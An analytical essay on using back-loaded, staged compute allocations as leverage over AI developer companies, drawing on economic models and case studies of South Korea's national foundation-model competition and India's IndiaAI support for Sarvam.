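Making later instalments larger than earlier ones, or back-loading, is useful even in relationships with no fixed end. In Thomas and Worrall's model, a foreign company invests in a country every year, and the country can seize that year's output but would then lose all future investment. The country corresponds to the AI developer, and the company to the state that provides compute. If the country doesn't value the future enough, a company that pays it the same share every year must keep its investment small to avoid tempting it. The company does better by delaying the country's share. As the delayed payments come closer, the country has more to lose by seizing anything, so the company can safely invest more. Investment starts low and rises, in some cases to the level that would be best if contracts were enforceable.

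Thomas and Worrall mention companies that did this. Imperial Oil, for example, cancelled its Cold Lake tar sands project in Canada in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government brought in a new energy programme. When it resumed the project, it planned to invest in six stages. One executive said, "We want to make sure the incentives are still there."

Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, showed how general the result is. In his model, one party must honour the current agreement but may decline the next, while the other can break an agreement at any time, much like a state and a developer. He studied efficient agreements, where no other agreement the parties would keep could make one of them better off without hurting the other. When the parties cannot write an enforceable contract for the best outcome, every efficient sequence of agreements eventually reaches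 the terms that are best for the party that can break them. The other party's bargaining power affects only how long that takes.

A reward deters breaches only until it is paid, so one due in five years deters them in every year until then. In Ray's example of a lender and a borrower, the loans grow from one period to the next while the borrower hands over everything it produces. Then the loans level off, and the borrower keeps all the surplus from then on. Because there is no last loan, the borrower always has another year of good terms to lose. A developer with five growing instalments, however, loses its reason to comply on the day it receives the biggest one, which is also the compute for its largest model. Back-loading therefore works best in a programme that levels off and continues.

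The provider, too, has an incentive to drop the developer once the large instalments fall due, because it has already benefited from the early years of small ones and could start again with a newcomer. Ray acknowledges that if the provider could do this without loss, back-loading would be impossible and the terms would have to stay the same throughout. Back-loading becomes possible again if the provider would lose a lot by replacing the developer, or if other developers can see how it treated this one. A state that has spent years helping a developer adapt to its supercomputer meets the first condition to some extent. It meets the second if it publishes its reviews and the reasons for its decisions.

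The developer's doubts about receiving promised compute affect the choice between schedules. After the fourth growing instalment, the developer has 40.5 at stake if it is sure that it will receive the fifth by complying. If it puts that chance below 74%, the amount at stake falls below 30 and the threat fails. Under the gentler schedule of four instalments of 33 and one of 68, a 2% doubt is enough to make the threat fail.

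### The cost of starting small

Small early instalments slow the developer down. Under the growing schedule it receives 30 in the first two years, compared with 80 under the equal one. If a useful model takes compute worth 80, the developer can finish it in the second year with equal instalments but must wait until the fourth with growing ones. By then competitors may have made the model obsolete, or the developer may have run out of money with nothing to sell.

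A developer that expects to fail also has less reason to comply. The 74% threshold above applies to the combined chance that the developer survives until the last instalment and that the state pays. If small early grants gave a start-up a 30% risk of closing in the fourth year, the growing schedule would fail in that year, just as the equal one does. Even a developer certain to survive would rather have its compute sooner. Discounted to the day of the first payment, the programme is worth 200 to it as a single grant, 164 in equal instalments and 148 in growing ones. In Thomas and Worrall's model, the corresponding drawback is that the company invests too little in the early years.

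Starting small also limits what a provider can lose to a developer it has misjudged. Suppose a developer breaches after every instalment whatever the consequences, and the provider catches half its breaches. The developer receives the full 200 if the provider grants everything at once. With equal instalments, it receives an average of 77.5 before it is excluded or the programme ends, and with growing instalments it receives 39.4.

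Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, modelled a partnership in which neither side knows whether the other is trustworthy and the two jointly decide how much to put at stake. He found an equilibrium in which they start small, and showed that it is the only one to pass a strong test of whether partners would want to renegotiate. *Starting Small and Commitment* adds that two trustworthy partners can cooperate by starting small, however pessimistic they are about each other at first. In the best arrangements it identifies, partners soon reveal whether they are trustworthy.

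A provider shouldn't count on a small first grant of compute to expose an untrustworthy developer, because it does so only if the developer breaches early. Under the growing schedule, a developer that breaches after the first instalment gains 30 and loses 68.9, so a patient developer with bad intentions complies, just as an honest one does. Early compliance therefore tells the provider less about a developer's intentions when the schedule deters early breaches more strongly.

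A small first grant can reveal competence more reliably, because a developer that cannot train a good model usually cannot pretend to have done so. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) studies buyers who place a trial order with a firm in a developing country to learn whether it can handle a large project. Rauch and Watson weighed the delay and direct cost of the trial against the risk of losing a large investment on a partner that proves incapable. A pilot is therefore worth more to a provider when the developer is an unknown start-up than when it has already released a model of the required size.

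One experiment suggests how much larger the later payments should be. In *Building rational cooperation on their own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018) had students play a prisoner's dilemma twice with the same partner. The total stakes were fixed but could be divided unevenly between the two rounds. Andreoni and Samuelson had found in an earlier study that pairs earned most with about a third of the stakes in the first round and two-thirds in the second. A smaller first round made it less risky to cooperate and learn about the partner, but too large a second round made defecting at the end too tempting. In the new sessions, the students chose the split themselves. They moved towards almost the same division and earned more with it than students whose split a computer had drawn at random. These results depend on some students being willing to cooperate in the last round, which a provider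 cannot assume of a company, but an oversized final stage would tempt a company to defect at least as strongly.

### A developer that can buy its own compute

Research on government debt raises a more fundamental objection. No court can easily force a country to repay foreign lenders, so economists asked why countries repay at all. One answer was that a country that defaults loses its reputation, and with it the chance to borrow. *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* (1988) describes an equilibrium in which countries never repudiate their debts, because they would lose more in the long run from losing a trustworthy reputation than they would gain in the short run. A country that cares little about the future may face a lower limit on its borrowing. Whether a developer complies depends on the same comparison between long-run loss and short-run gain.

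Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, argued that reputation alone cannot support such lending under fairly general conditions. Suppose a country borrows in bad years and repays in good ones, and the only penalty for default is that nobody will lend to it again. If lenders expect to get their money back, at some point the repayments still due to them must exceed what they will lend in future. The country can then default, invest the money it would have repaid, and draw on those investments in later bad years instead of borrowing. This protects it at least as well as before and leaves it with money to spare. Lenders foresee this, so they never make the loan. Bulow and Rogoff concluded that lending to small countries must rest on direct sanctions, such as interference with a defaulter's trade.

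The developer's version of this strategy is to train its first model on public compute, sell access to it, and use the revenue to buy its own chips. It then has much less to lose from exclusion. A start-up with no revenue or investors may be unable to train anything without the last growing instalment, which is worth 90 to it. If it succeeds early and can rent the same compute for 50, exclusion costs it only that 50. The amount at stake after the fourth instalment falls from 40.5 to 22.5, and the threat fails. A programme that succeeds in building up a company therefore weakens its own leverage over that company, as India's did with Sarvam, which outgrew its government grant. If the state gives the developer chips instead of hours on a state-owned machine, the developer has something like savings from the first day.

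Free compute differs from a loan, however, because the developer never pays for its allocations. If they stop, a rich company can use its savings to buy the compute it would have received, but it still loses the market price of that compute. A country gains by defaulting once it owes more than it can expect to borrow. The developer's equivalent of repayment is whatever it gives up by keeping its promises, so it gains by breaking them once it would give up more than the remaining allocations are worth. That point always comes in a programme that ends, but it need not come in an open-ended one with large free allocations. The objection does apply in full to a state that sells compute at the market price.

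Bulow and Rogoff's argument also requires that someone will sell to the defaulter on normal terms. A developer with money may still be unable to get chips if suppliers have promised all of them to larger customers. It may also need compute faster than it can earn the money to buy it, particularly if each new model costs several times as much to train as the last. The remaining leverage therefore depends on the chip market, which can change during a programme.

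A provider can also offer things that are hard to buy. Thomas and Worrall list ways companies protect themselves against seizure, including technology that is hard to operate without outside help and a continuing supply of innovations. A state could similarly combine compute with access to public data, or with engineers who know the machine. The developer would then lose more by leaving than the price of the chips.

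A state can still directly sanction a developer that needs no more compute. It can write a financial penalty into the original grant or require the developer to repay the grant's value after a breach. Both measures work even after the last instalment, if the state can prove the breach and the developer has assets that the state's courts can reach.

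## South Korea's national AI model competition

South Korea has run a staged allocation on a national scale since August 2025. Its Ministry of Science and ICT wants a Korean foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that other companies can adapt to their own tasks, and pays for chips that competing teams use to build one. About every six months, it reviews the teams' models, removes at least one team and keeps supporting the rest. The ministry chose five teams from 15 applicants, according to Inven Global's *Naver Cloud, UpStage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research*. The teams are consortia led by Naver Cloud, part of the country's biggest internet company; SK Telecom, a phone company; LG AI Research, the LG group's laboratory; NC AI, which comes from the games industry; and Upstage, a start-up.

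The Asia Business Daily's *Only the Top 2 Will Survive* described the original plan to keep four teams in the first half of 2026, three in the second half and two in 2027. Renting 1,000 chips for one team in the second half of 2025 cost 31 billion won. The ministry also bought 10 billion won of training data for the teams and gave each one 2.8 billion won to build its own datasets. Each team had about 768 chips in the first half of 2026. The ministry then raised that to about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. In *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*, 안 (2026) reported an official's estimate that rent for the third stage would be about 40 billion won per team (about $30 million at the autumn 2026 exchange rate), or 120 billion won for all three.

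| Stage | Teams | State chips planned for each team | Who leaves at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 5 | 1,000 (31 billion won) | Naver Cloud and NC AI |
| First half of 2026 | 4 | About 768 | Motif Technologies |
| September 2026 to January 2027 | 3 | About 1,000 (40 billion won) | One team, in February 2027 |
| 2027 | 2 | 1,000 | – |

The number of chips hardly grows between stages, but the last allocation covers a whole year. At the third stage's price, it would be worth about 80 billion won to each finalist, so the programme is somewhat back-loaded.

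In return, the ministry asked for models that reach 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones and work in both Korean and English. The models also had to be "independent", meaning built by the team itself. In the first review, standard tests counted for 40 of the 100 points, scores from a panel of ten outside experts for 35, and scores from 49 experienced AI users for 25. Safety was only one part of a set of tests worth 10 points, which also covered mathematics, general knowledge and the handling of long texts.

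### Naver's borrowed encoders

On 15 January 2026 the ministry removed two teams, although it had planned to remove one. NC AI had scored too low. DigitalToday reported that Naver Cloud was among the top four on points, but the ministry ruled that its model was not independent.

The dispute was about encoders, the parts of a model that turn pictures or sound into numbers the rest of the model can process. Naver had used unchanged weights from an existing open model for its video and audio encoders. DigitalToday reported that Naver acknowledged using the vision encoder of Qwen, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba publishes for anyone to use. The ministry objected that Naver had skipped part of the training, though Naver had broken no licence.

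The original rule was less clear than the ministry's verdict. The project notice defined an independent model as a domestic one whose developer had done everything from the design to pre-training, and contrasted it with a derivative made by fine-tuning a foreign model (training it a little further). Naver had put foreign components into a model it had otherwise trained itself, and the definition does not obviously settle that case. When the ministry announced the results, it specified that a team could use open-source components but had to initialise their weights, which means discarding the values produced by someone else's training and training the components again.

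The government said its guidelines had included relevant wording and examples, and that it had explained what independence meant at information sessions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026). If one of those examples covered a borrowed encoder, Naver had fair warning. At the press briefing, someone asked whether a threshold for disqualification had existed from the start. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, replied by discussing the project's aims and the treatment of companies that re-entered, as translated in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026). He also promised more specific standards for the next round, with scores based on how much of the training a team had done itself, which suggests the first standards had left some room for doubt.

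After the controversy began, Naver said that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed ones made up only a small part of the model. The ministry did not take this into account because it came too late. Ryu said that Naver had not asked about encoders in advance and had not offered its explanation before the evaluation. The two accounts of the briefing differ on how late the explanation came. Inven Global reported that the evaluation had already ended, while The Asia Business Daily reported that it was still under way, in which case the experts could presumably still have read a short statement. Naver then had ten days to object formally but accepted the decision, so nobody judged its explanation on the merits.

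The ministry detected the breach easily. Its experts read each team's technical report and training logs, and Naver had disclosed in its report that it used the weights unchanged. A company planning to deceive the ministry would probably not have disclosed this. Naver more likely thought that its encoders were acceptable or that nobody would mind, so the case is poor evidence on whether the threat of exclusion deters a developer that knows it is breaking a rule. Teams that expect to be punished for frank reports also have a reason to write vaguer ones, though the training logs give the ministry some protection against this.

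The case is better evidence that a provider may carry out its threat against a strong developer. The ministry removed a leading company that had met the performance standard, and then had to reopen selection to find a replacement. It could do this partly because it had good alternatives. LG AI Research had scored 90.2 points against an average of 79.7, and ten other consortia had applied in the original call.

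### What Naver stood to lose

Naver had never received any of the project's chips for its own model. Naver and SK Telecom were supplying chips to the project in 2025, and under the original rules they would qualify for free chips only from the second half of 2026. By excluding Naver, the ministry therefore withheld compute worth 40 billion won for that half-year. If Naver had reached the last two, it might also have received compute worth 80 billion won for 2027.

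Naver could build its next model whether or not the state renewed its support. DigitalToday reported that the company owned a cluster of 4,000 B200s, four times as many chips as the project would have lent it. Naver estimated from simulations that the cluster could train a 72-billion-parameter model in about six weeks, compared with 18 months on its older machines. Another 1,000 chips would still have been useful, since they would have increased Naver's capacity by a quarter and cost a good deal to rent.

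Naver also had an easy way back. The ministry immediately announced an open call for one more team, and the two teams it had just removed could apply. Ryu said their first-round results would not count against them. The new team would get the same chips, data and total project time as the others. In the earlier example, even a one-year exclusion had only a fifth of the deterrent effect of a permanent one, and Naver could have returned within months if it had replaced its encoders and won the call.

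Naver declined on the day of the announcement, and NC AI and Kakao, another large internet company, also stayed out. In Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026), people in the industry explained that a newcomer would have to divert staff and resources from other work to compete against teams that had started months earlier, and that the companies that had already lost had since settled on other plans. Owning plenty of hardware can't be the only reason for declining, because NC AI was not one of the project's chip suppliers and had been in line for state chips from the beginning. For large companies, the publicity may well have mattered more than the chips. The ministry lets its teams call themselves "K-AI" companies, and publicly losing that title is also a penalty.

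Smaller companies had more to gain. One person in the industry told Financial News that chances to use high-performance chips with government support were extremely rare in South Korea, and that a start-up might benefit even if the ministry later removed it from the competition. Motif Technologies, a start-up with a small research staff, took the open place.

### Back on state chips within six months

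Naver was excluded only from the model competition. On 24 June 2026 it signed an agreement with the National IT Industry Promotion Agency, which had also helped to run the competition. The state buys 4,120 advanced chips, and Naver installs them in its data centre and operates them until 2031. In return, Naver may use 1,576 of them for its own purposes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Secures Rights to Use 1,576 GPUs in Government Project*, whose headline gives a value of 245.7 billion won. Naver's share is about 38% of the chips, and over 50% more than the competition offers each team.

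Naver receives these chips in return for housing and running the state's hardware, a job the state also gave to Samsung SDS and Elice. Refusing to deal with Naver would have left the state with one fewer experienced operator, so its bargaining position was weaker than in the model competition, where it had other teams to choose from. A chip is equally useful to Naver for training whichever programme it comes from, so anyone there who had worried in January about losing state compute had much less reason to worry by the end of June.

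In September, the ministry made a second award, for a model specialised in cybersecurity. Two consortia applied. Naver Cloud led one, which included LG AI Research, and SK Telecom led the other, which included Upstage. Naver Cloud's consortium won 256 B200s for ten months, according to Money Today's *Naver Cloud Consortium Wins Government's 'Security-Specialized AI' Project*. The ministry had previously excluded Naver Cloud, while SK Telecom and Upstage had survived both reviews. The experts assessed technical ability, experience, the development plan and the likely market and wider effects. Money Today did not list past compliance among the criteria.

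This award is a small staged allocation. The consortium receives chips for five months, and whether it keeps them for another five depends on an interim evaluation. If the evaluators stop the support, they withhold about 920,000 chip-hours, which would cost over 8 billion won at the price the ministry pays in the main competition. That loss might matter to the consortium's smaller members, but Naver has more than 15 times as many B200s of its own as the award provides.

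Kakao also won state support in another way. In August 2026, the government picked consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT to provide a free AI service to the public. According to *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입* (서, 2026), the 2027 budget plan for that service was 250 billion won, enough to rent about 2,000 B200s. Those chips are for running the service, so Kakao cannot simply train its next model on them.

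In South Korea, a developer's outside options included other programmes of the same ministry, as well as the cloud companies and foreign governments that usually come to mind. Each programme had sensible reasons for choosing Naver, and a permanent ban over two encoders would have been disproportionate. The ministry could, for example, have asked a returning applicant to show how it had corrected the earlier problem. If later programmes ignore what happened in earlier ones, a developer that breaks a rule loses only the rest of one programme, however much compute the state acquires.

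### Motif's elimination

On 18 August 2026 the ministry announced that Motif had come last overall and would leave the competition, even though it had done what the ministry asked. Its model, Motif 3, scored 47 that month on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used international benchmark, ahead of Upstage (37), SK Telecom (35) and LG AI Research (31). The ministry itself said Motif had the best model from any country outside the United States and China.

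The scoring explains how this was possible. Benchmarks still counted for 40 points, but the international index made up only 25 of them. In *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, Lee (2026) reported Motif's complaint that its 16-point lead over LG had shrunk to about four. Multiplying each index score by 0.25 to fit the 25-point scale would produce this change, turning Motif's 47 into 11.75 and LG's 31 into 7.75. The best and worst teams were 5 points apart in the user evaluation and 2.4 apart in the expert one, so a team could easily lose a four-point lead there. Ryu said Motif had done somewhat worse than the others on usability and applicability. The ministry had increased the weight of usability in the expert assessment from 10 points to 15, and said that it had agreed the criteria with the companies and published them beforehand.

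Motif filed an objection asking for detailed scores, the experts' reasons, and confirmation that users had tested the models without knowing who had made them. It also asked for a reassessment, though it said it was not trying to get back into the competition. The ministry had published averages and the gaps between teams but withheld each team's scores because it feared that publishing them might harm the companies. By 11 September, the ministry had dismissed the objection and put off explaining its specific reasons, according to a headline in ZDNet Korea, which also published 이 (2026), *독파모 끝까지 간다*.

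The ministry may have been right about the result. A model can do well on a benchmark and still be awkward to use, and the state wanted models that Korean companies would adopt. The ministry had asked Artificial Analysis, the company behind the index, whether any team had tuned its model to the test, and it found no evidence of systematic memorisation. Nobody accused Motif of breaking a rule. When a journalist asked whether the government would help Motif, Ryu said that the company could apply to other programmes like everyone else, and that special measures for one company would be inappropriate.

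Naver had received much the same treatment after a breach. Both companies lost their place in the competition and could apply for other support. NC AI is an even closer comparison, because the ministry removed it on the same day as Naver. Ryu told journalists that every team except Naver had met the design and training requirements, so NC AI received the same penalty as Naver without breaking the same rule.

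### Competing for renewal

The condition for deterrence in the earlier sections assumed that a developer that keeps its promises will normally receive the next allocation. In a contest, a developer may keep its promises and still lose the allocation. The effect is similar to excluding compliant developers by mistake, except that the provider excludes them deliberately and announces in advance how many developers it will exclude.

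A team has less to lose by breaking the rules if it expects to be eliminated anyway. At the start of the Korean competition, the five teams expected one of them to be eliminated at each review. A team that considered itself average therefore had an 80% chance of receiving chips in the second stage, 60% in the third and 40% in 2027. At the third stage's price, those allocations are worth about 31, 40 and 80 billion won, or 151 billion in total. If following the rules had guaranteed renewal, a team would have risked all 151 billion by breaking them. An average team risked only about 81 billion, because it would probably have been eliminated at some point anyway, and a team that expected to come last at the first review risked nothing.

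A contest can also give a team a new reason to break the rules. Suppose a team has a 50% chance of surviving the next review if it does all its own training, and an 80% chance if it takes a shortcut that the reviewers miss. If they notice the shortcut, they remove the team. Its overall chance with the shortcut is 80% multiplied by the probability that the reviewers miss it. The shortcut therefore improves the team's chance unless the reviewers catch at least 37.5% of such cases, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. For a weaker team, whose chances are 20% without the shortcut and 60% if it goes unnoticed, the reviewers would have to catch at least two-thirds.

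A larger prize does not help deter cheating here, because it raises the value of surviving honestly and the value of surviving by cheating in the same proportion. The detection rate the ministry needs therefore stays at 37.5%. In the earlier cases, by contrast, a developer gained a fixed amount from a breach, and a larger future allocation could outweigh that gain. If the ministry renewed every team that kept the rules, a shortcut could not improve any team's chance of renewal, and even a small risk of detection would be a reason not to take it.

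Competition weakens the incentive to fulfil some duties more than others. Using an already trained encoder saves work and may improve a model's results, and Naver had promised a model that handled text, images and sound within a few months. Teams in a contest are therefore tempted to break rules about training from scratch. They could also neglect careful safety testing if it takes time away from raising their scores. A duty like filing a report has little effect on a team's ranking, so competition weakens the incentive to fulfil it only by making renewal less likely.

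The ministry held a contest because it had too few chips to give every capable company enough for a large model. Ryu acknowledged that the competition had "created a stigma for companies that were eliminated", but called that risk unavoidable under the circumstances (Nam, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The contest may have made the teams work harder. The ministry said that by the second review they had narrowed the gap to the world's best models, and the American research group Epoch AI listed all four of their models as notable.

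A provider that has to choose among compliant developers can still treat them better than developers that break the rules. It could keep a small allocation for teams that lose on performance alone, and count their compliance in their favour when they apply elsewhere. If a losing team kept a quarter of its chips, it would still have something to lose by breaking a rule. But this would leave the winners with fewer chips, which was the problem the contest was meant to solve. 서 (2026) asked several experts about the third review in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게*. Ahn Kwang-seob, an adjunct professor at Sejong University, argued that the eliminated teams' next six months would show whether the government really wanted to build up the industry rather than just rank companies. Kim Jang-hyun of Sungkyunkwan University wanted specific usability targets set in advance so that companies could prepare for them and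 accept the outcome.

The ministry has started to do this by discussing the third-stage criteria with the teams, and it plans to have each company sign a statement that it has understood them. That would make it much harder for a team to say later, as Naver might have, that a rule was unclear. It would not help a team that understands and follows the rules but still comes third.

### A prize that kept changing

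The three remaining teams also had to judge whether the government would do what it had promised. Ryu said the government had from the beginning described the project's aim as a "moving target", with goals and tests that would change as AI advanced. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic previewed a much stronger model, Claude Mythos, and the ministry began to doubt whether the existing plan was enough. Companies and experts told the ministry that giving each team 1,000 chips would not close the gap.

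By late August the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, was publicly questioning whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier was still valid. In September, reports appeared that the ministry was reconsidering the whole project, including whether to hold the final review. The ministry responded that it had not decided to end the project. Bae then wrote on Facebook that the third review would go ahead as planned (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*).

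At a press briefing on 2 October, Ryu confirmed that the ministry would choose two finalists, but reports differ on what they would then receive. Nam reported that the ministry still planned to provide each with 1,000 chips throughout 2027. 안 (2026) reported in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* that Ryu said the ministry was still considering whether to support them in the same way or differently. That night, the ministry clarified that it would choose the finalists in February 2027 and continue the fourth stage of support as originally planned.

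Such doubts weaken the state's leverage even if it eventually delivers everything. With three teams competing for two places, an average team has a two-thirds chance of an allocation worth about 80 billion won, so the expected value of the third review to that team is roughly 53 billion won. If the team thinks the ministry has only a 50% chance of delivering the chips, that falls to 27 billion. The teams had also put their own staff and money into the project and could not easily recover them, which exposed them to hold-up. Placing the 2027 money in escrow would have given them some protection against a change of plan.

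The new plan is much larger than the old one. The ministry proposed to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) to develop a frontier model. Of this, 3.9 trillion would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion for training data, and private investors would have to put in matching sums. The government would take a stake in the project instead of making a grant. Depending on the terms, a shareholder can keep some influence over a company after the company has used the chips, but a provider of free compute cannot. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) gave March 2027 as the starting date and reported concern over whether the finalists would still get the support the ministry had promised.

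According to 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐"*, Bae told parliament on 23 October that the ministry had first considered giving the frontier programme to the competition's two finalists. It decided on a separate open call instead, because going from about 1,000 chips per company to 10,000 or more might look like favouritism. The open call was fairer to companies outside the competition, such as Naver and Motif, which can now apply. But it also removed what would have been by far the largest reward for reaching the end of the competition with a clean record.

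The ministry can restore part of that reward. It intends to consider the third review's results when it chooses where to invest, and it is considering an incentive for the finalists, though Ryu said this must not distort how the state distributes its resources. If the chips were free, raising a company's chance of receiving 3.9 trillion won's worth by even two percentage points would be worth 78 billion won, about as much as a finalist's whole allocation for 2027. The actual value would be lower because the state is buying a stake and the company must find matching money, but the comparison suggests that a good record could be worth a great deal if the ministry said in advance how it would use it.

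The 2027 budget, which parliament passed on 2 December 2026, includes 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and people to start developing a top-tier model, according to 김 (2026), in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부*. Some people in industry and universities want the state to buy Korean AI services as well as pay for their development. Edaily's *내년 독파모 3차 모델 나오면 국방에 즉시 적용해야* (2026) reported a proposal that the armed forces adopt the third-stage models as soon as they appear. Such orders could give the ministry another way to reward good conduct after February. It will have chosen its finalists by then, and the competition's plan includes no further allocation for them after 2027.

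## India's compute grant to Sarvam

India has so far kept adding developers to its programme, whereas South Korea removes them on a timetable. The five-year IndiaAI Mission has a budget of 103.7 billion rupees, a little over $1 billion. It had received 506 proposals for AI models by the end of April 2025, according to IndiaAI's *Building India's Foundational AI Models* (2025). It chose the start-up Sarvam first, in April, and three others in May. By August 2026 it had selected 20 proposals, according to a parliamentary reply reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

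Cloud companies own most of the chips. They bid to supply each type, and the mission lists the companies that match the lowest bid. When an approved user rents chips from one of them, the mission pays part of the bill. *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), a release from India's IT ministry (MeitY), gives the lowest bid for a six-month rental of Nvidia's H100 chip as 139 rupees an hour, compared with a published market price of 400.50 rupees. The ministry said the mission would then cover up to 40% of the cost.

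This arrangement limits the government's leverage, because a developer removed from the programme loses only the discount and can still rent the same chips from the same cloud company. A state that runs its own supercomputer has more leverage because it can refuse access to the machine itself.

Model builders can also receive grants and compute credits, which they can spend only on chips. The mission's call for proposals makes this support "subject to milestone-based disbursements", so on paper it is a staged allocation. The mission may later provide more funding in return for shares, on terms both sides accept. Sarvam gave the government compulsorily convertible debentures, which are loans that must later convert into shares.

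### Duties that outlast the compute

Most of the call, which the newspaper Janmabhumi reprinted, lists what applicants must show in advance, such as a capable team and a realistic timetable. The developer owns the model, but the government receives a perpetual licence to use it for public purposes, the one term that clearly continues after the developer has used the compute. The mission's chief executive said developers could sell access to their models while the government kept "full autonomy" to use them for the public good, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*.

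The licence needs little enforcement because the government can run the model without the developer's cooperation once it has a copy of the weights. If the developer publishes the weights, the government can download them.

Maintenance is harder to secure because it takes work every year. The call asks for a clear plan to maintain, evaluate and improve the model over time. A developer that lost interest after two years would leave the government with a valid licence to an outdated model. Experts assess the plan when they choose a proposal, but the call does not specify how long the developer must follow it or what happens if it stops. IndiaAI's *Information Webinar on Call for Proposals for India's Foundation AI Models* says that successful applicants sign "formal funding or investment agreements", which may be stricter. But according to the website veda.ng, the terms of Sarvam's debentures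 were still unpublished in August 2026.

The call neither stops a developer from selling access to other companies' models nor requires it to train its own from scratch. The chief executive told applicants they could build on existing open-source models if they could convince the experts, whereas Naver lost its place in South Korea over two borrowed encoders. Sarvam had a more specific assignment, which *IndiaAI Mission selects three new start-ups for building India's own foundation model* describes as an open-source model with 120 billion parameters, for use in government and public services.

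### How much the state paid

Sarvam reportedly received 4,096 H100s for six months, but published figures for the state's share of the cost range from a quarter to all of it. PIB's *India AI Stack* (2026), a government paper, says the IndiaAI Mission funds up to 25% of start-ups' compute costs through grants and equity. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar put the mission's discount at 40%. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* relayed a report, based on an unnamed source, that builders of foundation models paid nothing.

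The same Outlook Business article supports the lower figure in Sarvam's case, giving a subsidy of 987 million rupees on a total cost of 2.47 billion, or 40%. The total also agrees with the tender, since 4,096 chips at 139 rupees an hour each cost 2.46 billion rupees for 180 days. The 2.47 billion is therefore the price before any subsidy, and Sarvam would have had to find about 1.48 billion rupees itself.

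The government's expected stake fits the 40% figure less well. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported in June 2026 that the debentures would convert into 1 to 2% of a company valued at about $1.5 billion. At that valuation, 987 million rupees would buy only about 0.7%, while the full cost of the chips would buy a little under 2%. The government may have negotiated a lower share price than later investors paid. Or it may have paid 40% as a subsidy and financed some of the rest through the debentures, in which case both reports would be partly right. The 40% figure has better support, but confirming it would require the contracts.

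The amount of compute Sarvam received is also uncertain. According to the parliamentary reply of August 2026, 9.3 million GPU hours were approved for 237 projects. The chips reportedly allocated to Sarvam would alone have supplied about 17.7 million GPU hours in six months. Either the large model builders were counted separately, or Sarvam received much less compute than the press reported.

### Private money arrives

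Sarvam used the subsidised chips to train a model with 105 billion parameters, and also released one with 30 billion. The larger model has fewer parameters than the 120 billion announced, but S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, has presented it as a product of the support and did not describe it as a shortfall.

Sarvam then raised $234 million in the first part of a funding round led by the Indian company HCLTech. By late October it had raised $346 million in 2026, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam dominates Indic AI funding in 2026 with 87% share* (2026). This made the company less dependent on state support. A second allocation of the same size, with the same 40% subsidy, would save it roughly $10 million, or 3% of what it had raised that year.

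Exclusion would cost Sarvam more if it also lost the tender price. *IndiaAI's Absorption Ceiling* (Tarry Singh, 2026) puts the mission's prices about 42% below commercial rates. At commercial rates and without a subsidy, the same chips would cost Sarvam roughly $30 million more, or about 9% of the money it had raised. That is a substantial expense, but the company could now pay it.

The next allocation could be larger, because the government is supporting Sarvam's work on a trillion-parameter model. If this takes ten times as much compute, a 40% subsidy would be worth roughly $100 million to Sarvam, enough to influence even a well-funded company. But it would cost about 9.9 billion rupees, nearly all of the mission's 10 billion rupee budget for the 2026–27 financial year, so Sarvam would have good reason to doubt a promise of that size.

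### Chinese models on Token Factory

In November 2026 Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that sells businesses access to AI models running on chips in India. It offers Sarvam's own 105-billion-parameter model, Google's Gemma, and the Chinese models DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, according to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026). All these models have published weights, so other companies can run them.

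The launch drew criticism because the mission is meant to reduce India's dependence on foreign technology. Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026) called Sarvam the "poster child" for India's effort to create AI services suited to its languages and cultures. Kumar replied that Sarvam had used the subsidised chips to train its own model and was running the others on chips it had "privately procured, without any government support".

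On 25 November, Krishnan told reporters that the government did "not see any misuse" of its support (Webindia123, *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row*, 2026). He said that AI companies needed revenue and that several other start-ups had approached the ministry with similar services. Government departments were using some of these services themselves, partly because running open models in India keeps data in the country. The call for proposals contained no rule that Sarvam's new business would have broken.

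Krishnan based his answer partly on "what Sarvam has told us", which is weaker evidence than the chips' usage records. But Kumar's account is plausible. The 105-billion-parameter model was already out by August, so its training had finished before Token Factory opened. Even if the subsidised chips are kept separate, the subsidy can still help fund a developer's other businesses, because a developer has more left to spend on other hardware when the state pays part of its training bill. A provider that objects to one of those businesses would need a condition about that business, because a condition about the subsidised chips would not affect it.

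If the ministry had wanted Sarvam to withdraw the Chinese models, it would have had few ways to force the company to do so. It could not take back the chip-hours. A shareholder with 1 or 2% cannot normally decide what a company sells, and this one would profit if Token Factory did well. The ministry could have threatened to stop supporting the trillion-parameter model, but carrying out the threat would have put the ministry's best-known project at risk.

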